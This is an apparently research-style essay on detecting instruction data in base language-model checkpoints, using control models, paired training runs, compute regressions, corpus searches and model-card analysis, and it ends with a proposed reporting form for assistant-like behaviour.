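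The easiest control is a checkpoint whose training text predates chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares OpenAI's davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", metal made before atomic testing could contaminate it. If an old checkpoint shows a behaviour, chatbot text isn't necessary for that behaviour. Refusals from LLaMA 1 and Pythia suggest that this is true of refusing.

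The reverse argument is much weaker. If a new checkpoint answers bare commands and an old one doesn't, the cause could be chatbot text in the new one's training data, but the new checkpoint has usually also had more training on cleaner data.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) removed some of these differences in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture on FineWeb. According to its model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin was trained on the same number of tokens and exists for controlled comparisons.

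The twin did better on standard benchmarks, but leaving out questions that make no sense from the perspective of 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. This makes them a fairly good pair for the tests of assistant behaviour, which Levine and colleagues didn't run on the base checkpoints.

Three differences besides the date would remain. Levine and colleagues had to use scanned documents, and errors in the scans make training less efficient. In their experiments, a model trained on uncorrected scans performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The subject matter also differs. Some later text got through their filter, since talkie has information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany.

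A more basic problem is that text from before 1931 lacks web forums as well as chatbot transcripts. If the modern twin answered more questions than talkie, either could be the cause. The same objection applies to Ranke-4B, a set of models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, and to the 7-billion-parameter model that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained on 54 billion tokens in *A Language Model from 1913*.

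Models with cut-offs just before and after November 2022 would suit this purpose better. Two candidates are Kelly and colleagues' yearly checkpoints and ChronoGPT, a series with a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists ChronoGPT. Comparing checkpoints from 2021 and 2024 would keep the forums in both corpora, but if the later checkpoint continues the earlier one's training, it has also seen more tokens.

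### Successive checkpoints of one run

Two checkpoints from the same run, taken before and after instruction data enters, share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of their training text. But instruction data often arrives in mid-training, along with a lower learning rate and richer text, and the later checkpoint has also seen more tokens. Any of these other changes could contribute to a difference between the two checkpoints.

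Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, show that these other changes can raise benchmark scores by themselves. They trained Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, at a constant learning rate for most of its 2.8 trillion tokens. They then lowered the rate to 1% of its peak and added more books, papers and encyclopedias. Scores rose sharply when this last phase began, even in a version without instruction data.

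The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing would give 25, also jumped once with no change in the recipe. It rose from about 26 to about 33 between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, with the same data mixture and a constant learning rate. The Bilibili team can't explain the jump. Anyone who had only the checkpoints from before and after it might well have concluded that the developer had changed the data.

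Checkpoints saved at short intervals reduce this problem. If the answering rate rises sharply within a few billion tokens of the instruction data being added, while the learning rate has barely changed, a gradual cause is unlikely. But better web text added at the same time could also explain the rise.

### Paired training runs

The strongest control is a pair of training runs that differ only in the instruction data. The earliest large example in this literature is the Instruction Pre-Training experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which trained control models on the same number of tokens of plain web text. Adding the instruction-response pairs raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 45.1 to 46.6 for the 500-million-parameter model and from 48.6 to 49.7 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

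The augmented runs also included the data that Cheng and colleagues had used to train the pair-writing model, repeated four times. To check whether this data alone explained the gain, they trained a third 500-million-parameter model on web text plus the data, without the new pairs. It averaged 44.4, lower than the model trained on web text alone, so the gain seems to have come from the new pairs.

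*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) objects that this experiment doesn't show whether the small gains survive heavy post-training. That is fair if the goal is a better final model, but it doesn't bear on how the base checkpoint behaves.

The effect was much larger in Bilibili's experiment. Li and colleagues trained two versions of one checkpoint for 50,000 steps each, with a falling learning rate. The only intended difference was that instruction data made up 7% of one version's training data.

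| Benchmark | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

The drop on HellaSwag isn't enough to conclude that instruction data makes a model worse at continuing text, because the score rose with instruction data in the pair of models that Bilibili released. Those models had a longer final phase, and scored 62.63 without instruction data and 80.69 with it. The report doesn't describe what the instruction data contained, and the content of that data may matter as much as the quantity.

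The scoring could also have exaggerated the gains. For ARC and HellaSwag, Li and colleagues scored each model twice, once on the full text of the options and once on the option letters, and kept the higher score. A model that learns to answer with a letter such as "B" can gain from this without knowing more science.

Paired runs also don't show whether a difference comes from the format or the content of the added data. The model that wrote the pairs for Instruction Pre-Training, for example, may have added knowledge that the original web pages lacked. To address this, Patel and colleagues required at least 80% of each answer to be excerpts from the source document. They then trained one model on the original documents and another on an equal number of tokens consisting only of instruction-answer pairs made from those documents.

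On the 300-billion-token corpus, the model trained on pairs scored 33.0 on MixEval, a mixture of questions from academic benchmarks, and the model trained on documents scored 24.0. When a judge model compared their responses to typical user requests, it preferred the model trained on pairs 63.6% of the time. Patel and colleagues also trained a model on Cheng and colleagues' published data. It scored 19.8 on MixEval, compared with 17.8 for a model trained on plain documents from the same corpus, so a second group replicated the modest benefit of Instruction Pre-Training.

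Training only on instructions is far more extreme than what developers normally do. It also made the model consistently write long answers and assign low probability to short ones, even where a single letter would have been enough. The other tests could check for this pattern.

Smaller amounts of instruction data may have effects that appear only after further training. *OctoThinker* (2025) compared mid-training mixtures with and without about 1% instruction data. The models trained on instruction data began to outperform the others after 150 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A tester who examined only the base checkpoints might have found no difference.

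These experiments measured benchmark scores or response quality, not answering rates on bare prompts, refusals, output variety or persona, so the best evidence about instruction data is mostly not about assistant behaviour. Measuring that behaviour should take little work because Bilibili has released three suitable checkpoints: one from before the learning rate fell, one from the end of training without instruction data (Index-1.9B-Pure), and one from the end with it (Index-1.9B).

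| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Before the final phase and Pure | Number of tokens, learning rate, share of curated text |
| Pure and Index-1.9B | Instruction data |
| Before the final phase and Index-1.9B | All of these |

Suppose the three checkpoints answered 30%, 45% and 90% of bare prompts. Then 15 points of the rise would come from the ordinary effects of late training and 45 from the instruction data. A tester who compared only the checkpoint from before the final phase with Index-1.9B would attribute all 60 points to the instruction data. With one training run of each kind, the tester couldn't tell how much the results would vary by chance, and a 1.9-billion-parameter model may not behave like a large one, but the three-way comparison would still be better evidence than anything published so far.

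### Adjusting for training on the test task

Most checkpoints have no such twin. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) offers a statistical substitute for the twin when comparing benchmark scores. Training on the test task means training on the kind of task a benchmark uses, such as multiple-choice questions, but not necessarily on the benchmark's own questions. Instruction data in pretraining is one of the paper's main examples.

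They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted the equation

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*.

*A* is a model's accuracy and *C* is its training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Below the compute threshold *c*, accuracy stays at *r*, the level expected by chance. Above it, accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute at the rate *α*. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, and *ε* is random error. The coefficient *θ* is therefore the average accuracy advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

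They chose November 2023 because technical reports began to mention instruction data and similar practices around then. Moving the date two months either way made little difference.

The newer models' advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests the newer ones had already learned most of what it taught.

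Two further experiments make this explanation convincing. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models, and the copies then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU than the originals. They then fine-tuned both groups, which removed the gap.

The other experiment changed the question format. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the test compared the probabilities of the full answers. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. If this lead came from knowing more or having memorised the test questions, it should have appeared in both formats.

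The adjustment works less well when the fine-tuning data doesn't resemble the test. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it reduced the newer models' advantage only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, which was still significant. The fine-tuning questions mostly had four options, and when the test questions were also cut to four, the remaining gap was no longer significant.

### Whether the adjustment works for assistant behaviour

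Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues were studying base models, so they left out IFEval, which tests instruction following. They therefore didn't test their adjustment on assistant behaviour, and there is good reason to doubt it would work unchanged. LLaMA-7B answered almost everything after about 8,000 fine-tuning examples. If a tester fine-tuned every checkpoint on 100,000 instructions, nearly all of them would answer at close to the maximum rate, and the differences between them would disappear, whatever their cause.

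The method is meant to adjust for familiarity with the question format, which distorts benchmark comparisons of models' knowledge. In a test of how assistant-like a base checkpoint is, the adjustment would remove the very familiarity the tester wants to measure.

The regression on compute is still useful if the answering rate on bare prompts replaces accuracy and *N* is set to 1 for checkpoints with documented instruction data. *θ* would then estimate how much more often those checkpoints answer than others of similar compute. Controlling for compute would account for much of the effect of capability. The regression would need dozens of checkpoints tested in the same way, and it would underestimate the difference if the comparison group included checkpoints with undocumented instruction data.

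The gain from fine-tuning could also be informative. A checkpoint that rises from 90% to 95% had already learned most of what it needed about answering, unlike one that rises from 45% to 95%. But a small gain doesn't show the source of that earlier learning, which could be forum answers, pasted chatbot transcripts or a developer's instruction dataset.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* comes closest to a real test. After the same reinforcement learning, the base checkpoints of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 finished within half a point of each other on IFEval. OLMo 2 scored 70.4, more than 17 points lower. (The results table names OLMo 2 as the third base model, but the text names Qwen3-8B.) The training evidently didn't bring all three to the same level, though it may have narrowed the gaps.

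### Searching open corpora

When a developer publishes the training text, a tester can search it directly for instruction data. Šekrst used infini-gram, an index that counts exact phrases in very large text collections, and found no occurrences of "as an AI language model" in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus.

A count of zero for that phrase is good evidence that a corpus contains few ChatGPT transcripts but poor evidence that it contains no instruction data, because a question followed by a short answer needn't include the phrase. A fuller search would also look for chat markers, lines that begin with "User:" or "Assistant:", and passages from public instruction datasets. Someone would have to read a sample of the matches, since scripts and support logs use similar labels.

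The search also has to cover the checkpoint's mid-training data, which may come from a separate collection and is where instruction data is most likely to be. Even a complete search shows only that the instruction data was present. Showing that it caused the behaviour requires a paired run, in which the model is trained again without that data.

### What can be inferred from a closed corpus

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can reliably detect training on a test task from the outside, since existing methods for finding out what a model has seen work only partly. For a closed corpus, the most a tester can do is estimate how strongly a result favours instruction data. If *D* means that the corpus contained it and *R* is the result, then

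*P*(*D* | *R*) / *P*(not *D* | *R*) = [*P*(*D*) / *P*(not *D*)] × [*P*(*R* | *D*) / *P*(*R* | not *D*)].

The strength of a test result as evidence is the ratio of how often it occurs in checkpoints with instruction data to how often it occurs in those without. Suppose that 95% of checkpoints with instruction data answer nearly all bare mathematics questions, but so do 60% of checkpoints without it. Starting from even odds, this result would raise the probability of instruction data only to 61%. Now suppose that 30% of checkpoints with instruction data can write tool calls in their sibling's exact format without seeing it in the prompt, compared with 2% of the others. From the same starting odds, this result would raise the probability to 94%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown because so few checkpoints with known training data have been tested.

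The test results also can't be combined as if they were independent. A chatty style learned from web transcripts could raise the answering rate, lower the variety and change the wording of refusals at the same time, so three positive results may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Specific results are therefore the most persuasive. If a checkpoint reproduces long passages from a public instruction dataset when given an empty user turn, that is strong evidence that the text was in the corpus. Correct use of a sibling's special tokens is nearly as strong, provided the checkpoint does much worse when untrained tokens replace them. A high rate of answering bare commands is moderate evidence, and it is stronger if a checkpoint of similar capability from before ChatGPT continues the same commands instead of answering them. Refusals, low entropy and good answers after a helpful prompt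 are weak evidence because each has several other plausible causes.

If a developer hasn't described a recent checkpoint's training data, that data is fairly likely to include instruction data even before testing, so a positive result changes little. A negative result can be more informative. If a capable checkpoint continues most bare commands instead of following them, and doesn't respond differently to its sibling's chat markers, it was probably trained on little instruction data in those formats, though it may have been trained on some in another.

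The amount of instruction data is much harder to infer, because answering rates level off early. The tests also cannot show whether the developer included the data deliberately or collected it by accident in a web scrape.

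## Reporting the results in model cards

Most people who download a base checkpoint will never run these tests, so developers should report the results where those people will see them. The obvious place is the model card, a short document that developers publish alongside a model's weights.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its two sample cards describe a smile detector and a toxic-comment classifier, but much of the proposal suits base checkpoints too. For example, it lists the camera as a factor that can change a face detector's results, and the prompt format affects a base checkpoint in a similar way. It also asks for confidence intervals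 and an explanation of how the developer calculated them.

Model cards need only basic details about training data if the developer considers it proprietary. The card for the toxicity classifier, for example, lists its data as proprietary and adds a sentence about forum comments. A base checkpoint's card could follow the same rule without ever mentioning instruction data.

### The Trinity Large cards

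Arcee AI published three checkpoints from the training run of Trinity Large, its 400-billion-parameter model. TrueBase comes from 10 trillion tokens into pretraining, before the learning rate began to fall. Base comes from the end of pretraining, at 17 trillion tokens, and Preview is a lightly post-trained chat model. In its blog post *Trinity Large*, the company says that most base releases have some instruction data "baked in" and that TrueBase has none. The checkpoint's model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, repeats the claim and offers the checkpoint to researchers who want to study what a model learns from pretraining alone.

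The card for the later checkpoint, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, describes it as "prior to any instruction tuning". This rules out an instruction-tuning stage, but the pretraining text could still have included instruction data. A line further down the card, "Instruction data: None", seems to rule that out too.

That line conflicts with the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. To extend the model's context, Arcee trained it on a dataset of about 117 billion tokens, which included "instruction-style data". Part of this data came from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks written as instructions, and the rest was mathematics and code. Arcee says it included this data to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions, which suggests the model already had some. According to the card, Base includes this context extension.

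Base most likely did see instruction data, at the very end of its training. The line could still be true if Arcee had published weights from before the extension, and the card does list as a limitation that there was no tuning beyond the original window of about 8,000 tokens. But the same card gives a context length of 512,000 tokens after extension. The limitation was probably copied from the TrueBase card, where the same wording appears and is correct. A later copy of the card, Hugging Face's *Trinity Large Base*, has a different licence and lists a newer reasoning model, but it keeps both lines.

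The instruction-style text was only part of the extension dataset, which is equivalent to 0.7% of 17 trillion tokens. But it came last in training, and a model can learn to answer from relatively little instruction data.

Arcee's claim about TrueBase depends on what counts as instruction data. Arcee's data partner rephrased web text for the corpus and turned some pages into question-answer pairs. The technical report describes the same mixture in every phase of pretraining, with more mathematics and code in later phases, so TrueBase was probably trained on some of these pairs. Patel and colleagues made their instruction data from web documents in much the same way. A developer who counts only chat-formatted examples as instruction data can honestly report none, but a tester who also counts question-answer pairs would disagree.

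TrueBase is still a useful checkpoint for comparison. VentureBeat reports that it predates the second and third phases of pretraining, when developers typically introduce instruction data. But Base, like most later checkpoints of a run, differs from TrueBase in much more than instruction data.

Both cards include a table of benchmark scores, with the number of worked examples and the standard error for each. On MATH500, TrueBase scored 48.2% and Base scored 65.2%, each with a standard error of just over 2 points. Nearly all the tests put worked examples in the prompt, so they don't measure whether either checkpoint answers an instruction given without examples. The tables do show that a card can fit a dozen or more results with their uncertainty.

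### Other cards, templates and tags

The card for a smaller checkpoint, Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, doesn't mention instruction data. It sensibly warns that the checkpoint isn't suitable for chatting without fine-tuning, but that warning doesn't measure how assistant-like the checkpoint already is.

The label "pre-anneal" can also be misleading. Arcee uses it for both this checkpoint and TrueBase, meaning that the learning rate had not yet started to fall. The smaller model had been trained on 8.8 trillion tokens. According to the technical report, the first two phases of its data contained 7 trillion and 1.8 trillion tokens, so it had apparently finished the second phase. TrueBase stopped during the first phase or at its end. If instruction data was introduced in the second phase, only the smaller model's checkpoint would have been trained on it.

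The model card for talkie's modern twin is more useful to testers because it gives the details they need to use the checkpoint as a control.

The files that accompany a model card can also affect the results. The base checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came with a chat template that inserts "You are a helpful assistant" when the user supplies no system message. On the download site, the user ehartford proposed deleting the template in *no chat template in base model*. Deletion would stop chat software from quietly adding an assistant persona, but it would also remove a record of the markup the developer intended. A better solution is to keep the template in the documentation and state whether the pretraining text used it.

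Arcee's template avoids the problem in another way. In a user's copy of the *Trinity-Large-Base* repository on Hugging Face, the template adds a start-of-text token and leaves the message unchanged, so chat software in effect sends a bare prompt. The sample code on the page with the later card sends the question "Who are you?" through the checkpoint's template. This is a fair test of who speaks by default when the template is Arcee's, but Qwen's would insert a statement that the checkpoint is an assistant just before the question.

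A tag on a download page is even weaker evidence. The page for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Mini-Base* has the tag "conversational" but no indication that anyone tested the checkpoint in conversation.

### Existing disclosure standards

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sets out what developers should publish with a model. Its list for model cards covers model details, intended uses, factors, evaluation, risks and mitigations. The framework also includes a data card that describes each dataset's composition, collection and preparation. A developer could report instruction data under these headings, but the lists don't require it.

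Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data is one of the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The researchers added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored some companies for the first time, so reduced disclosure may not explain the whole fall. A company's score is also weak evidence about any particular checkpoint.

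The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open models, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the required form. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

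Parts of the template would help a tester. The provider must give the latest date of its data, state whether it created synthetic data for training, and name the models on the market that wrote it. But the form has four gaps for anyone looking for instruction data:

- It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training together, so a "yes" for synthetic data may refer only to text that a base checkpoint never saw.
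- It doesn't require the exact mix of sources. The middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.
- A provider must list a public dataset individually only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data used for that type of content. A general description is enough for a smaller instruction dataset.
- The synthetic-data section excludes text that a model merely cleaned or enriched, and it's unclear whether a rephrased web page belongs there.

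A separate summary for the base checkpoint would fix the first gap. The European Commission lets several models share a summary only if its content would be identical for each. Microsoft AI already states in its data summary which training stage its synthetic text was used in.

Neither Mitchell and colleagues' nine sections, nor the framework's lists, nor the Commission's template asks how a base checkpoint responds to instructions.

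### A reporting form

The form below combines the methods described so far and is not an existing standard. It has one table for what the developer knows about the data and another for what anyone with the weights can measure. The entries describe an invented checkpoint, Example-8B-Base.

| Data disclosure | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 12 trillion tokens, after the learning rate fell, before context extension |
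| Latest text in the corpus | March 2026 |
| Instruction data added | None in the first 11 trillion tokens, 5% of the last trillion |
| What it contains | Questions, commands and tool calls, with refusals in 2% of the pairs |
| Question-answer pairs made from web pages | 3% of tokens throughout |
| Models that wrote synthetic text | Each model's name and version |
| Chat markup in the training text | The sibling's template, in half of the added instruction data |
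| Chatbot text in the web scrape | Not searched |

The stage at which instruction data was added matters as much as its share. The added data makes up only 0.4% of this checkpoint's training text, but it is concentrated in the last twelfth of the run. The separate row for question-answer pairs avoids the argument over TrueBase by letting readers decide whether to count them. The last row should offer "none found", "found" and "not searched", since a developer who never looked can't truthfully enter "none".

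The invented developer sampled the test outputs at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off, system prompt or opening words, and stopped each one after 256 tokens. A named judge model labelled the outputs for every measure except the branching factor, which is calculated from the checkpoint's own probabilities. A person checked 100 of the judge's labels for each test. The card links to every prompt and output.

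| Test | Sample | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers bare questions | 250 prompts | 86% | 81–90% |
| Answers bare commands | 250 prompts | 42% | 36–48% |
| Answers the same commands with plain labels | 250 prompts | 72% | 66–77% |
| Answers them in its sibling's template | 250 prompts | 82% | 77–86% |
| Answers them in that template with untrained tokens as markers | 250 prompts | 70% | 64–75% |
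| Refuses harmful requests, plain labels | 100 requests | 48% | 38–58% |
| Refuses harmless look-alikes, plain labels | 100 requests | 3% | 1–8% |
| Branching factor on bare commands, first 20 tokens | 50 prompts, 50 outputs each | 2.9 | 2.6–3.3 |
| Branching factor on stories, first 20 tokens | 50 prompts, 50 outputs each | 7.2 | 6.4–8.1 |
| Speaker calls itself an AI after "My name is" | 300 outputs | 6% | 4–9% |

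This checkpoint answers most questions but fewer than half of the bare commands. Plain labels raise the rate for commands by 30 percentage points, which means many of its answers depend on the prompt's layout. It does better with its sibling model's real markers than when untrained tokens replace them, which suggests it has learned something about the markup. Its stories are much more varied than its responses to commands, and it seldom introduces itself as an AI.

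The card should also break down the outputs that weren't refusals, for example into 32 that complied with the harmful request and 20 that only continued the text.

### Calculating the intervals

For a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 48 refusals in 100 requests, it runs from about 38% to 58%. The simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives almost the same answer here. For 3 refusals in 100, however, the simpler formula gives a lower limit below zero, which is why the Wilson interval is a better default for a card.

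An interval 20 points wide is too wide to support conclusions about small differences. If the next version of the checkpoint refused 55 of 100 requests, the change could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either way takes about 385 requests.

Eight responses to each of 100 requests aren't equivalent to 800 separate requests, because responses to the same request tend to be alike. The tester can account for this by bootstrapping, which means drawing 100 requests at random from the set (with repeats allowed), keeping each request's eight responses together, and recalculating the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates is the interval. The same procedure can give an interval for the branching factor.

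These intervals cover only random variation from choosing prompts and sampling outputs, not the judge's mistakes, so the card should also give the share of labels on which the judge and the person agreed. The interval for self-identification covers even less, since it applies to a single opening.

### A single score or a profile

A single "assistant-likeness" score would hide what most users need to know, although it would be easier to compare and more likely to appear in a ranking. Suppose one checkpoint answers 80% of bare commands and refuses 10% of harmful requests, while another answers 35% and refuses 55%. Both average 45%, but the first would be a bad starting point for studying how models learn to follow instructions, and the second for studying how they learn to refuse.

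The measures are also hard to combine into a single score. An assistant-like checkpoint tends to have a low branching factor but a high answering rate, and the branching factor has no fixed maximum. Any formula that combines the branching factor with percentages needs weights, and no set of weights would suit both a novelist and a safety researcher.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaking results down for a similar reason. Their smile detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall error rate would not have shown.

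If a card has room for only one number, the answering rate on bare commands is the best choice. It doesn't depend on a template and is better evidence of instruction data than the rate on questions. The card should link directly to the full table.

### Objections to the form

The most serious objection is that results depend on the prompt. A system prompt alone made Pythia refuse every harmful request, so any single rate could look arbitrary. A shared set of prompts makes checkpoints comparable, but the results may not hold for other prompts, and one wording may happen to match the format of one developer's training data. The tester should therefore run each test with at least three wordings and publish the lowest and highest rates along with the main one. If the lowest and highest rates are far apart, users can't rely on the checkpoint to behave consistently.

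The work involved is modest. The invented card needs 6,750 outputs, or at most 1.7 million tokens, about a ten-millionth of the number Trinity Large was trained on. Checking the labels is the larger task. At half a minute per label, checking 100 for each of the eight judged tests would take a person nearly seven hours. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so a better card may bring a developer more of them.

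A developer could also game the tests by training on the public prompts or choosing flattering settings. Developers have less reason to do this than with an ordinary benchmark, because they don't all want the same result. One who advertises a clean base checkpoint wants a low answering rate, while one who wants a helpful model may prefer a high one. Mitchell and colleagues admit that a card is only as reliable as its writers, and they recommend outside audits as well. A published checkpoint is fairly easy to audit because anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests. An independent group could also keep some prompts private and replace them periodically.

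Commercial secrecy affects only the first table. A company may regard its exact data mixture as a trade secret, and the European Commission deliberately protects the details of how providers curate their data. The form could instead offer ranges for each stage, which would disclose much less, such as "none", "under 0.1%", "0.1% to 1%", "1% to 5%" and "over 5%", along with "not disclosed". Bilibili has already published the exact share for one of its experiments. A company that selects "not disclosed" for every data field can still publish the test results, since outsiders could measure them from the weights anyway.
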